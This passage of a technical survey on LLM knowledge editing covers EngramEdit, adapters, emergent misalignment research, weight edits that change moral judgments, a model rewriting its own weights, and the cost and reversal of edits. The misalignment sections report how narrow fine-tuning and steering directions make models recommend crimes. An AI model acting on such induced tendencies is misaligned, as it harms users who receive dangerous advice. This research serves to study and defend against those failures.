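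Cai and colleagues list LongCat-Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as released models with related designs. LongCat-Flash-Lite has 68.5 billion parameters, of which 31.4 billion are in n-gram tables. It has no gate and averages the retrieved vectors with the ordinary token vector before the first layer. The other two use gates that depend on context.

### How EngramEdit writes a fact

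EngramEdit, the method that Cai and colleagues published in October 2026, changes a fact by changing the vectors for n-grams that end at the subject's name. It has four steps:

1. The model writes four paraphrases of the prompt, with different words before the subject's name where possible.
2. The method finds one vector $\delta$ that, when added to the memory's output at the end of the name, makes the new answer likely in all five wordings. It does this by gradient descent, much as ROME finds its target.
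3. It lists the n-grams of two, three and four tokens that end at that position in each wording. A matrix $A$ has a row for each wording and a column for each n-gram, with a 1 where the wording contains the n-gram and a 0 elsewhere.
4. It finds the updates that come closest to adding $\delta$ in every wording while keeping changes to frequently used entries small.

If the rows of $U$ are the updates to the n-gram vectors and the rows of $B$ are the changes wanted for each wording, the last step minimises

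$$\lVert AU - B\rVert^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j \lVert u_j\rVert^2$$

The penalty $\lambda_j$ is larger for n-grams that are shorter or more common on Wikipedia, because unrelated text is more likely to use them. Setting the gradient to zero gives $(A^\top A + \Lambda)U = A^\top B$, where $\Lambda$ has the penalties on its diagonal, so the solution is

$$U^* = (A^\top A + \Lambda)^{-1}A^\top B$$

This is ridge regression, as in UltraEdit. It solves for all the facts in a batch together, so an n-gram that several facts share gets one update that is a compromise between them.

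Suppose the edit changes Sri Lanka's capital to Kotte, each word is one token, and there are only two wordings. The table uses the paper's penalties for n-gram length and ignores frequency.

| | "Sri Lanka" | "of Sri Lanka" | "capital of Sri Lanka" | "in Sri Lanka" | "government in Sri Lanka" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Sri Lanka" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "The seat of government in Sri Lanka" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
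| Penalty | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Update | $0.15\delta$ | $0.29\delta$ | $0.53\delta$ | $0.29\delta$ | $0.53\delta$ |

Each wording gets a total of $0.97\delta$, nearly the full change. A new paraphrase with different words before the name would use only the "Sri Lanka" entry and get $0.15\delta$. With five wordings that share only that entry, the entry's update rises to $0.31\delta$, because changing it helps all five.

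The edit in this example is also likely to affect the prompt "The largest city in Sri Lanka", which contains two of the updated n-grams and gets $0.44\delta$, although its answer should stay "Colombo". ROME has a similar problem. The usual tests of EngramEdit wouldn't reveal this side effect because CounterFact's neighbouring prompts are about other subjects.

### EngramEdit's results

Cai and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to LongCat-Flash-Lite in batches of 100. They compared EngramEdit with MoEEdit, which edits the weights of the experts in one layer so that their combined output matches the target for each new fact. Like AlphaEdit, MoEEdit restricts the changes to directions that a sample of old text hardly uses, which also helps keep the router's choices stable.

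| LongCat-Flash-Lite, 2,000 CounterFact edits | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| Fine-tuning the experts in one layer | 94.9% | 63.6% | 43.8% |
| MoEEdit | 99.1% | 67.1% | 63.5% |
| Fine-tuning vectors for the subject's n-grams | 99.0% | 59.1% | 85.2% |
| EngramEdit | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |

Plain fine-tuning of the subject's n-gram vectors preserved neighbouring facts as well as EngramEdit did, so EngramEdit's advantage on neighbours seems to come mostly from changing only those vectors. Its advantage on paraphrases comes largely from the extra wordings. They raised plain fine-tuning's paraphrase score from 59.1% to 90.7%, while EngramEdit scored 75.0% without them. MoEEdit's score fell to 59.8% with them.

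Other experiments removed or changed parts of EngramEdit:

- Solving for each wording separately lowered the paraphrase score from 97.0% to 72.8%.
- Removing the heavier penalties on frequently used entries lowered the neighbour score only from 85.2% to 84.7%.
- Updating single-token entries as well lowered the neighbour score to 74.6%, since single tokens appear in far more unrelated text.
- Updating only four-token entries raised the neighbour score to 87.4% but cut the paraphrase score to 57.8%.

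EngramEdit preserved unrelated answers less well on ZsRE. After 2,000 edits, 5.3% of the model's predictions on unrelated questions had gone from right to wrong, and only 0.9% had gone from wrong to right. About 87% of the predictions that had been right before stayed right. With MoEEdit, 2.3% of predictions had gone from right to wrong.

MQuAKE requires the model to write its own answers to questions that combine several facts, while the CounterFact and ZsRE scores here don't require written answers. Cai and colleagues applied the edits from 3,000 MQuAKE cases and asked the model to reason step by step.

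| MQuAKE, with reasoning | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the experts | 12.6% | 3.6% | 9.7% |
| MoEEdit | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| EngramEdit | 36.9% | 20.1% | 15.1% |

Overall, EngramEdit answered about 25% of the questions correctly, nearly three times as many as fine-tuning, the next best method. Without written reasoning, it answered only about 6% correctly, roughly the same as fine-tuning. Reasoning probably helps because the model writes out the name of each intermediate subject, which activates that subject's updated entries.

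After 5,000 CounterFact edits, the model kept more than 96% of its average score on six general language tasks, each with only 100 examples. The largest drop was in judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

### When a paraphrase misses the updated entries

The model looks up memory entries by exact n-gram, so a paraphrase of a question can fail to activate any entry updated for the fact. For example, a question that refers to Sri Lanka as "Ceylon" won't activate an entry for "Sri Lanka". In a test with 4,000 unseen paraphrases, about 2% activated no entry that had been updated for their fact, and these accounted for half of all the failures.

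Conflicts between facts caused most of the failures on the edited prompts themselves. After 5,000 edits, only 433 facts shared an updated n-gram with another fact, but they accounted for 48 of the 49 failures.

Cai and colleagues turned off some of the new entries to confirm that the model was using them. Disabling each fact's updates, fewer than five on average, undid 89% of the successful answers, while disabling the same number of unrelated updates undid none.

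EngramEdit stores each update as a separate vector and adds it whenever the exact n-gram appears, leaving the pretrained tables unchanged. Different n-grams can hash to the same row, so changing a row could affect unrelated phrases. EngramEdit is therefore an added-parameter method that uses the model's existing lookup system. Cai and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the shared rows directly, which scored 93.9% on edited prompts, 40.7% on paraphrases and 66.6% on neighbours. That test changed the rows for every token in the prompt, not just the subject's name, so it doesn't show how much of the damage came from sharing rows.

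*A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write* (Kim, November 2026) describes a small model in which writing facts into n-gram tables failed. The last few tokens before an answer usually belong to a question template that many facts share, so those facts would all use the same entry. EngramEdit avoids this by editing at the subject's name and relying on later layers to carry the information to the answer.

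Kim instead stored facts in a separate layer that acts only if the subject's name appears in the last 64 tokens and the hidden state closely matches a stored key. The layer then raises the logit of the answer's next token above all others. After 10,000 edits, the model answered 99.9% of the edited questions and 97.4% of their paraphrases correctly, and 98.2% of its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same.

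### Adding n-gram tables to an existing model

In *When to Adapt*, Hou and Wang (2026) added n-gram tables to frozen Qwen3 models that had been pretrained without them. Their method, Engram Adapter, records which table rows the training text uses. For each type of n-gram, it looks up four rows and keeps them only if training used all four. A learned gate then scales what is kept.

The table shows Qwen3-8B after training on 10,000 news articles labelled by topic. The other columns test abilities that the training didn't target.

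| Qwen3-8B | News topics | Medical questions | Science questions | Legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.5% | 55.5% | 89.8% | 71.9% |
| LoRA | 90.3% | 57.9% | 90.5% | 44.7% |
| LoRA, one-tenth the learning rate | 87.0% | 57.3% | 89.7% | 61.1% |
| Engram Adapter | 86.5% | 56.8% | 89.5% | 72.5% |

The gentler LoRA run learned about as much as Engram Adapter but lost almost 11 points on legal reasoning. LoRA did slightly better on the medical and science questions, so Engram Adapter's advantage comes entirely from the legal tasks. Each row is from a single training run. On Qwen3-4B, where Hou and Wang averaged three runs, Engram Adapter scored 87.9% on news topics and a rank-32 LoRA adapter scored 90.2%. The two were close on most unrelated tests. These experiments trained the models to perform tasks, so they don't show whether added tables can store individual facts.

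The exact-match lookup didn't stop the adapter from activating on unrelated text. After training on news, it activated at 28% of the token positions in medical questions, though on average it changed the hidden states by only about 0.08% of their size. The mean KL divergence between the original and adapted models' outputs was 0.09, and 7.6% of the answers changed. Accuracy fell only from 53.65% to 53.60%, because almost as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

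## Can a small change alter a model's general behaviour?

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it give harmful answers about other subjects. An adapter with about 19,000 trainable parameters can cause this in a model with more than 14 billion. Engram Adapter, by contrast, left Qwen3's scores on most unrelated tests nearly unchanged.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. None of the answers mentioned the security flaws. Afterward, the models sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

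The usual test has another language model rate each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. The misalignment rate depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues found 20% of answers misaligned on eight selected questions but only 6% on a set of 48. When they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the code alone was not enough to cause it.

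Researchers at OpenAI got the same effect by training models on bad advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers also caused misalignment. Because a reward score conveys far less information than a written answer, the researchers took this as a sign that training was drawing on something the model had already learned.

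### A single rank-one adapter

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce the effect. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Up to 40% of the resulting models' answers were misaligned, and 99% were coherent, compared with 67% coherent in the earlier experiments on an open model. The effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters.

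Their smallest intervention was one rank-one LoRA adapter on the output matrix of a single feed-forward layer, halfway up the 48 layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. At rank one, LoRA's matrices $A$ and $B$ are vectors of 13,824 and 5,120 numbers, so the adapter has 18,944 trainable parameters. Whatever the prompt, the adapter can only add a multiple of $B$ to the hidden state.

Adding one fixed vector can change a model's answers on many subjects. Suppose it raises the log-odds of starting a harmful answer by 2. If the probability was 30%, it rises to 76%. If it was 1%, it rises to about 7%. If it was one in a million, it rises to about seven in a million, which no ordinary test would detect. The same vector can therefore seem to change the model's general behaviour on some questions while having almost no effect on others.

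A smaller adapter can cause more misalignment than a larger one. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with adapters of four different ranks.

| LoRA rank | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers | Insecure code, the trained task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 79% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 86% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 92% | 1.4% |
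| 64 | 1.3% | 93% | 5.4% |

Misalignment did not exceed 0.75% in any of five full fine-tuning runs on the same data. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter lacks the capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens a general tendency the model already has.

This pattern may be specific to their setup. They trained one adapter at each rank, and the rank-64 adapter also fitted the training data more closely, so rank wasn't the only difference. On the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model, misalignment stayed at about 2% or below at every rank. More capacity also didn't help when the training data were openly harmful. After training on bad medical advice, 25.1% of answers were misaligned with LoRA and 22.1% with full fine-tuning.

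### Do misaligned models share a direction?

If one vector is enough, models trained on different bad advice might all have learned the same one. Soligo and colleagues tested this in a second 2025 paper, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They averaged a model's hidden states over misaligned answers and over aligned ones, then took the difference:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{misaligned}} - \bar{h}_{\text{aligned}}$$

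The directions from different models were very similar, with cosines mostly above 0.8. Adding the direction to the original model's hidden states made the model misaligned. Removing the direction from fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment, even in models trained on other data.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that the similarity between directions depends on the format of the training data. On Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the figure for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. On Qwen2.5-32B, rewriting the medical advice as code made its direction less similar to the original's. The directions also failed to transfer. In an Olmo model trained on medical advice, removing the model's own direction cut misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction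 raised it to 15.3%.

High cosines can also be misleading because hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, so two unrelated differences may both point mainly along the directions that vary most. After Drake and Eberstadt rescaled the directions to correct for this, the cosine between their financial and sports directions fell from 0.57 to 0.04, and the closest pair, code and medicine, had a cosine of only 0.27. Their directions caused misalignment in other models too, but they overlap too little to be a single universal misalignment direction.

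Nadaf found better evidence that the relevant directions exist before fine-tuning. He gave the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical answers, preceded by an instruction that described the speaker as either reckless or careful. The differences in its hidden states gave a small set of directions that were largely the same across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions he had found to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. However, removing them during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so this method can't prevent misalignment while keeping the wanted part of the training.

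Models trained on similar data may also use some of the same attention heads. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three rank-32 adapters for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the medical, financial and sports datasets. They ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the hidden state in the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. The table shows what happened when they replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's.

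| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing five heads | After replacing five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts, and all three datasets consist of advice, so it doesn't answer Li and colleagues' objection about format.

### Why a general change is easier to learn

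In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues found that a model trained on bad medical advice can learn to give bad advice only about medicine, but that this required a penalty on KL divergence from the original model's predictions on other subjects. The general solution, giving bad advice on other subjects too, fitted the training data better and was more robust to small disturbances. These advantages help explain why gradient descent reaches it when nothing in the training data rewards good answers on other subjects.

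In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to reach a narrow solution by varying the learning schedule instead. They found no model that fitted the training data equally well and was clearly better aligned.

The general solution may be easy to learn because pretraining has already taught the model about people who give bad answers on every subject. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active in GPT-4o after fine-tuning, including one that represented a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and weakening it in fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reported misalignment rates of up to 62% after strengthening single features in four open models,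 and traced the features to web documents that included stories about villains and domination.

Li and colleagues think the persona explanation goes too far. They measured how far each test prompt was from the training data in the original model's hidden states, and found that the fine-tuned models gave less harmful answers to more distant prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only told to act evil showed no consistent pattern. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a tendency that fades with distance from the training data, which is hard to reconcile with a complete switch to another character.

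Small differences in the data can also distort these experiments. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. About 40 good examples seemed to remove the resulting misalignment, and the second round of bad advice did not bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again.

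### Weight edits aimed at behaviour

Some weight edits are meant to change a model's general behaviour. Geva and colleagues reduced toxic text from GPT-2 by fixing the coefficients of ten value vectors. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024) introduced DINM, which locates parts of a model linked to toxic output and edits their weights under a constraint that helps preserve general knowledge.

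A DINM edit based on one unsafe example also made models respond more safely to other kinds of unsafe request. The average score for this wider effect rose from 43.5% to 86.7% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 47.3% to 96.8% on Mistral-7B. The paper that introduced DINM calls the damage to general abilities relatively minor, but *Adaptive Detoxification* (2025) lists DINM among methods that either depend on specific facts to edit or struggle to balance detoxification against those abilities.

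In a factual edit, a spread from one example to many others would count as poor locality. Here the spread is the purpose of the edit, but it can also occur when the change is harmful. In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used factual editing methods to change how models respond to moral choices. In some edits, they used a scenario in place of the usual subject and a new action in place of the old answer. In others, they kept the action the same and changed the model's judgment of whether it was right.

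The benchmark has 1,001 scenarios from ten datasets, ranging from everyday manners to dilemmas without a clear answer. The main comparison tested ROME, FT-M fine-tuning and prompt instructions on nine open models. ROME and FT-M were highly effective at changing the models' responses to the edited scenarios, whether the new response was kind or harmful. MEMIT, LoRA and GRACE were broadly as effective in additional tests, so both editing weights and adding parameters could make such changes.

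Prompting was less consistent. On 20 commercial models, whose weights the researchers couldn't edit, instructions to behave well worked much better than instructions to behave badly. Newer models were generally better at resisting harmful instructions, but this doesn't protect against someone who can edit the weights.

Huang and colleagues then made a single edit and tested the model on other scenarios. Its accuracy on moral questions changed across several datasets, and ROME and FT-M again had larger effects than prompting. Judgments about justice and virtue changed most, while those about duties were more stable. The paper's formal goal is to leave every response outside the edited scenario unchanged, so these edits failed its standard for locality.

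The changes in accuracy don't necessarily mean that the models acquired new values. For example, an edit that makes the word "wrong" more likely everywhere would lower accuracy on a balanced set of right-or-wrong questions without changing the model's moral reasoning. This could explain some of the declines after harmful edits, but not the improvements after benevolent ones. In *Towards a Unified Paradigm of Concept Editing in Large Language Models*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2025) report a related problem, that editing neurons to control a concept tended to pick out patterns in the text instead of its meaning.

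### A model that edits its own weights

In these experiments, people or training algorithms chose the changes. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, let a model choose them. They gave each Qwen3.5 model its graded answers to practice mathematics problems and access to its weights. In each session, the model could run code up to 200 times to read or replace weights, and could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit or read its hidden states.

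The software blocked gradients and optimisers, so the model had to work out each change by writing code. The software also rejected changes to the input embedding, the final normalisation and the output layer, and edits that only rescaled a whole matrix.

In one test, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the model by overwriting eight rows of a feed-forward matrix with noise 200 times as strong as the usual spread of its weights. The undamaged model, told only that some values were corrupt, then tried to repair the copy. Its tools returned only the damaged weights, and it never opened the files containing the originals, although the software didn't block access to them.

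The 27-billion-parameter model first edited the earliest layers, but this didn't help. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and no more than about 162 in any other. The model capped extreme weights in the damaged matrix and, unnecessarily, in 19 others.

The damaged copy solved none of 200 new problems, the repaired copy solved 33.0%, and the original solved 58.5%. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised accuracy to 55.0%. The repair also raised the copy's average on six image tests from 7.3% to 70.2%, although the model had tested the repair only on text. Noise this strong is easy to find by looking for extreme values, so these results don't show that a model could find subtler damage.

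The table compares four sizes of model. The middle column gives the effect of each model's edit to its own undamaged weights.

| Parameters | Own weights, new problems | Damaged copy, new problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | No edit | No edit |
| 4 billion | Withdrew its edits after scoring 0% in its own tests | 0% → 0% |
| 9 billion | 47.5% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 27 billion | 57.2% → 58.3% | 0% → 33.0% |

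The 4- and 9-billion-parameter models added random noise to their weights. The largest model compared its hidden states on completed answers with those on answers that ran out of space. It then slightly weakened the direction that separated them in layer 8.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. The repair results support this, at least for four models from one family. The results on undamaged weights are harder to compare, because the largest model's successful session used a shorter answer limit, which left time for more tests. At the limit that all four sizes shared, the largest model withdrew its edit.

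The model's largest gain came from a later set of eight sessions, which added a check on reserved practice problems before the model decided whether to submit an edit. It submitted edits in three sessions and withdrew in the other five. The last edit added 0.5 to one kind of bias in every linear-attention layer (these layers keep a running summary of earlier text) and raised accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 points, to 63.8%.

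The edit mainly helped the model finish its answers. On one problem, the original model repeated the same sentence 549 times until it ran out of space, while the edited model stopped and gave the right answer. This is a change in general behaviour, and is little evidence of whether an edit can add new mathematical knowledge.

The paper also presents the rising accuracy over eight sessions as continuing self-improvement. But every session started from the original weights, so the edits didn't build on one another. The accuracies of three unrelated edits would be in rising order one time in six by chance.

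### How many parameters changed?

The number of changed parameters is a poor measure of an intervention's size, partly because it depends on how one counts. The rank-one adapter has 18,944 trainable numbers. Merging it into the matrix it modifies would change nearly all of that matrix's 71 million weights, but the model would behave the same as it does with the adapter kept separate.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) takes this further with TinyLoRA, which can adapt a model by training a single number. An earlier compact version of LoRA needs at least one trainable number for each matrix it adapts, which comes to 560 across the 80 layers of LLaMA-3 70B. TinyLoRA can share one number among all 560 matrices, so adjusting that number changes all of them.

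Changing many weights doesn't necessarily change general behaviour much. Llama-3-8B largely kept its general language abilities after 30,000 factual edits with StableEdit. By contrast, when Fan and colleagues added noise to eight rows of one matrix in a much larger model, it could no longer solve any of the test problems.

The usual locality tests could miss a change like emergent misalignment, because they mostly consist of questions about unrelated facts. A model might still name Lima as the capital of Peru while advising someone short of money to rob a bank.

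## What does each approach cost to make, run and undo?

ROME can rewrite a fact in about two seconds, but someone must first gather statistics about the model, which can take more than a day. A LoRA adapter doesn't need those statistics, but someone has to train it. If the adapter stays separate, it also has to be stored and loaded alongside the model.

### Preparing a model for edits

ROME and MEMIT both need the matrix $C$, which describes how strongly ordinary text uses each direction in key space. To estimate it, MEMIT's inventors collected keys from about 44 million tokens for every layer they edited. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, report that this takes 36 hours for GPT-J and about 40 for Llama-2-7B on one A6000 graphics card. At 2.7 seconds per edit, MEMIT could make 48,000 edits in 36 hours. A developer has to run this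 precomputation only once for each model.

Most of this work seems unnecessary. The editing formula inverts a matrix, which requires at least about as many independent keys as there are numbers in each key (16,384 for GPT-J). Using only this minimum made edits worse. With twice the minimum, which is less than 0.08% of the original 44 million tokens, edits to GPT-J worked about as well as with the full set. Llama-2-7B needed about 0.25%. With samples this small, preparation takes minutes at most. But Gupta and colleagues didn't test sequential editing or the model's general abilities, where a poor estimate of $C$ might do more harm.

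Ma and colleagues explain that UltraEdit and StableEdit don't need a large sample in advance, because each new batch of edits updates their running averages.

### Generating an adapter in one pass

Making a LoRA adapter normally takes a dataset and a training run for every change. A hypernetwork can replace these separate runs. In *Text-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained one to turn a written description of a task into an adapter in a single pass. After training on nine existing adapters, the hypernetwork produced versions that performed as well as the originals.

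Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, did the same for documents. Their hypernetwork reads the hidden states that a frozen model, Gemma-2-2B, produces while processing a document. It then outputs a rank-8 adapter for the feed-forward layers. For long documents, it generates an adapter for each chunk of about 8,000 tokens and stacks them, so the rank grows with the document. Training minimises

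$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\,\|\,p_{\theta + H(c)}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $c$ is the document, $x$ is a question, $y$ is an answer and $H(c)$ is the adapter. The model with the adapter should therefore make the same predictions as the original model with the document in its prompt.

Context distillation has the same goal but trains a new adapter for each document, using questions that another model writes about that document. The table compares the two methods on questions about long documents. A score of 1 means performing as well as the original model does with the document, truncated if necessary, in its prompt.

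| | Score | Time per document | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA, all layers at once | 0.86 | 0.21 seconds | 11.5 GB |
| Doc-to-LoRA, one layer at a time | 0.84 | 0.55 seconds | 3.8 GB |
| Distillation, 5 questions | 0.70 | 73 seconds | 79.4 GB |
| Distillation, 25 questions | 0.75 | 465 seconds | 59.9 GB |

On two other sets of long documents, Doc-to-LoRA scored only about 0.5, roughly the same as distillation.

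Training the hypernetwork took around five days on eight H200 graphics cards, or 960 card-hours. In that time, the same cards could have distilled about 7,400 documents with 25 questions each. Charakorn and colleagues have to train a hypernetwork for every new target model, so the method saves computation only if a developer processes many documents before replacing the model.

The generated adapters can also worsen the model's answers to unrelated questions. The researchers gave Doc-to-LoRA the sentence "You are a useful assistant" in place of a document, then asked questions about other subjects. The model's score fell from 0.201 to 0.096, whereas with distillation it was 0.211. They suspect that the hypernetwork learned to produce adapters suited only to questions about the document, because its training data contained no others.

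*SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different design, in which information from the model's later layers also helps determine the adapter weights for earlier ones. With either system, adapters accumulate as new documents arrive. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combines the hypernetwork's internal vectors for several documents and converts the result into one adapter of fixed rank. This worked better than merging the finished adapters.

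### Storing 1,000 personal versions

Suppose 1,000 users each have a rank-16 adapter for Llama-7B. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *S-LoRA*, say that developers typically adapt the four attention matrices in each layer. Each is 4,096 × 4,096, so its adapter has 131,072 numbers. Over 32 layers, this comes to

$$131{,}072 \times 4 \times 32 \approx 16.8 \text{ million numbers}$$

Each user's adapters take up about 34 megabytes at two bytes per number. Adding adapters for the three feed-forward matrices in each layer often improves learning but raises the total to 80 megabytes.

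| | Per user | 1,000 users, including the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters on attention matrices | 34 MB | 48 GB |
| Adapters on attention and feed-forward matrices | 80 MB | 94 GB |
| Separate edited copies of the whole model | 14 GB | 14,000 GB |

Weight edits can take less storage than the last row shows, because a developer could store only the difference from the original weights, as an adapter. For one ROME edit to this model, the adapter would contain 15,104 numbers, or about 30 kilobytes.

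### Serving many adapters at once

A weight edit or merged adapter adds no parameters and no delay. *LoRA* (2021) presents this as one of the main benefits of the adapter method it introduced. Modules that stay separate add both parameters and delay, and some, such as Transformer-Patcher, grow as corrections accumulate.

Merging becomes a disadvantage when a server has many users with different adapters. Graphics cards are most efficient when they process many requests together, but requests for differently merged models can't share a matrix multiplication. S-LoRA keeps the adapters separate, so the server can compute the original matrix's output, $Wx$, for all users in one batch. It then adds each user's adapter output, $B(Ax)$, using special routines that handle adapters of different ranks. For a rank-16 adapter on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, $B(Ax)$ takes less than 1% as many multiplications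 as $Wx$.

S-LoRA keeps all the adapters in the computer's main memory and copies only the ones used by the current batch to the graphics card. While that batch runs, S-LoRA predicts which adapters the next batch will use and starts loading them. Sheng and colleagues tested this with rank-8 adapters for Llama-7B on one A100 card with 80 gigabytes of memory.

| Adapters | S-LoRA, requests per second | Separate merged models | Hugging Face PEFT, swapping adapters between batches |
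|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 7.99 | Out of memory | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 7.64 | Out of memory | Not tested |
| 2,000 | 7.61 | Out of memory | Not tested |

S-LoRA's throughput fell by only about 5% when the number of adapters rose from 5 to 2,000, because the number active in any one batch stays limited. Five merged copies of the model take up about 70 gigabytes, which leaves little memory for processing requests. In another test, merging was faster with one adapter but slower with more than two, because the server spent too much time switching between them.

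These comparisons are from 2023, when the rival systems had little or no support for serving many adapters. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes newer systems, including FastLoRA, which does extra arithmetic so that different users' adapters can also share a batch. The extra arithmetic is worthwhile mainly when there are many users. Engram also notes that smaller adapters load more quickly and make text generation faster.

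### Undoing a change

Removing a separate module restores the original model exactly. Undoing a weight edit or a merge requires a saved copy of the original weights or a record of the difference. For a ROME edit to Llama-7B, a backup of the one changed matrix takes about 90 megabytes.

Undoing an edit by subtracting the change from the weights may not restore them exactly because of rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. Subtracting 0.003 then gives 0.997, which rounds to about 0.996. Restoring the weights from a saved copy avoids this problem.

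Removing one correction out of many can be harder than removing them all. Deleting a GRACE entry removes its stored answer, but if adding that entry shrank a neighbour's radius, the radius stays smaller. A LoRA adapter trained on 1,000 facts has no separate part for each fact, so removing one usually means more training. With sequential weight edits, a developer can subtract the change one edit made, but the later edits were calculated with that edit in place.

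You can check what a separate module does by running the model with and without it and comparing the next-token distributions. The same test works for an edited model if the original weights are available, and subtracting one set of weights from the other shows which matrices changed. But neither an adapter file nor a weight difference lists the affected facts in words, so you have to guess which prompts to try unless the developer kept a record. SERAC is easier to check because it stores its edits as text.

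### Finding and reversing an edit without the original

Someone who downloads a model may have neither the original weights nor a record of any edits. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to recover this information from the edited weights alone. They mainly studied single edits made with ROME or an improved version of it.

Their reversal method uses the singular value decomposition to split the edited matrix into rank-one pieces. ROME's update is also a rank-one matrix, and it can be large enough to dominate the strongest few pieces. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest piece had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the update. In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several pieces. The researchers removed up to 15 of the strongest pieces and tested whether the model returned to its original answer. The table shows the best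 setting for each model.

| Model | Pieces removed | Original answer restored | New answer remains | KL divergence from original, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% | 6.04 → 0.01 |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% | 11.57 → 0.22 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% | 10.07 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% | 8.99 → 1.62 |

The strongest pieces also contain some of the original model's weights, so removing them could damage the model's other behavior. Llama 3 did about as well on six general tests after the reversal as it had with the edit in place, which is reassuring, but the comparison doesn't include the original model.

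The same operation can help detect edits. Youssef and colleagues removed between 0 and 15 pieces and counted how many different continuations the model gave for the same ordinary text. GPT-J averaged 1.37 continuations with unedited weights and 2.46 with edited ones. Llama 3 averaged 1.36 and 1.84. With no unedited version for comparison, Llama 3's smaller gap would make it harder to tell whether a given model had been edited.

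They also trained models to name the new answer an edit had inserted. For each of 600 training edits, they put the edited matrix into the model, gave it the same meaningless input, and trained other weights in that layer to output the new answer. On new edits made with ROME, this method identified the answer 99% of the time for GPT-2 XL and 91% for Qwen2.5. It doesn't identify the subject, so "Rome" could come from an edit about the Louvre or someone's birthplace. The training edits also seem to have started from the unedited model, which someone checking for edits in this situation wouldn't have.

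### Surviving later training

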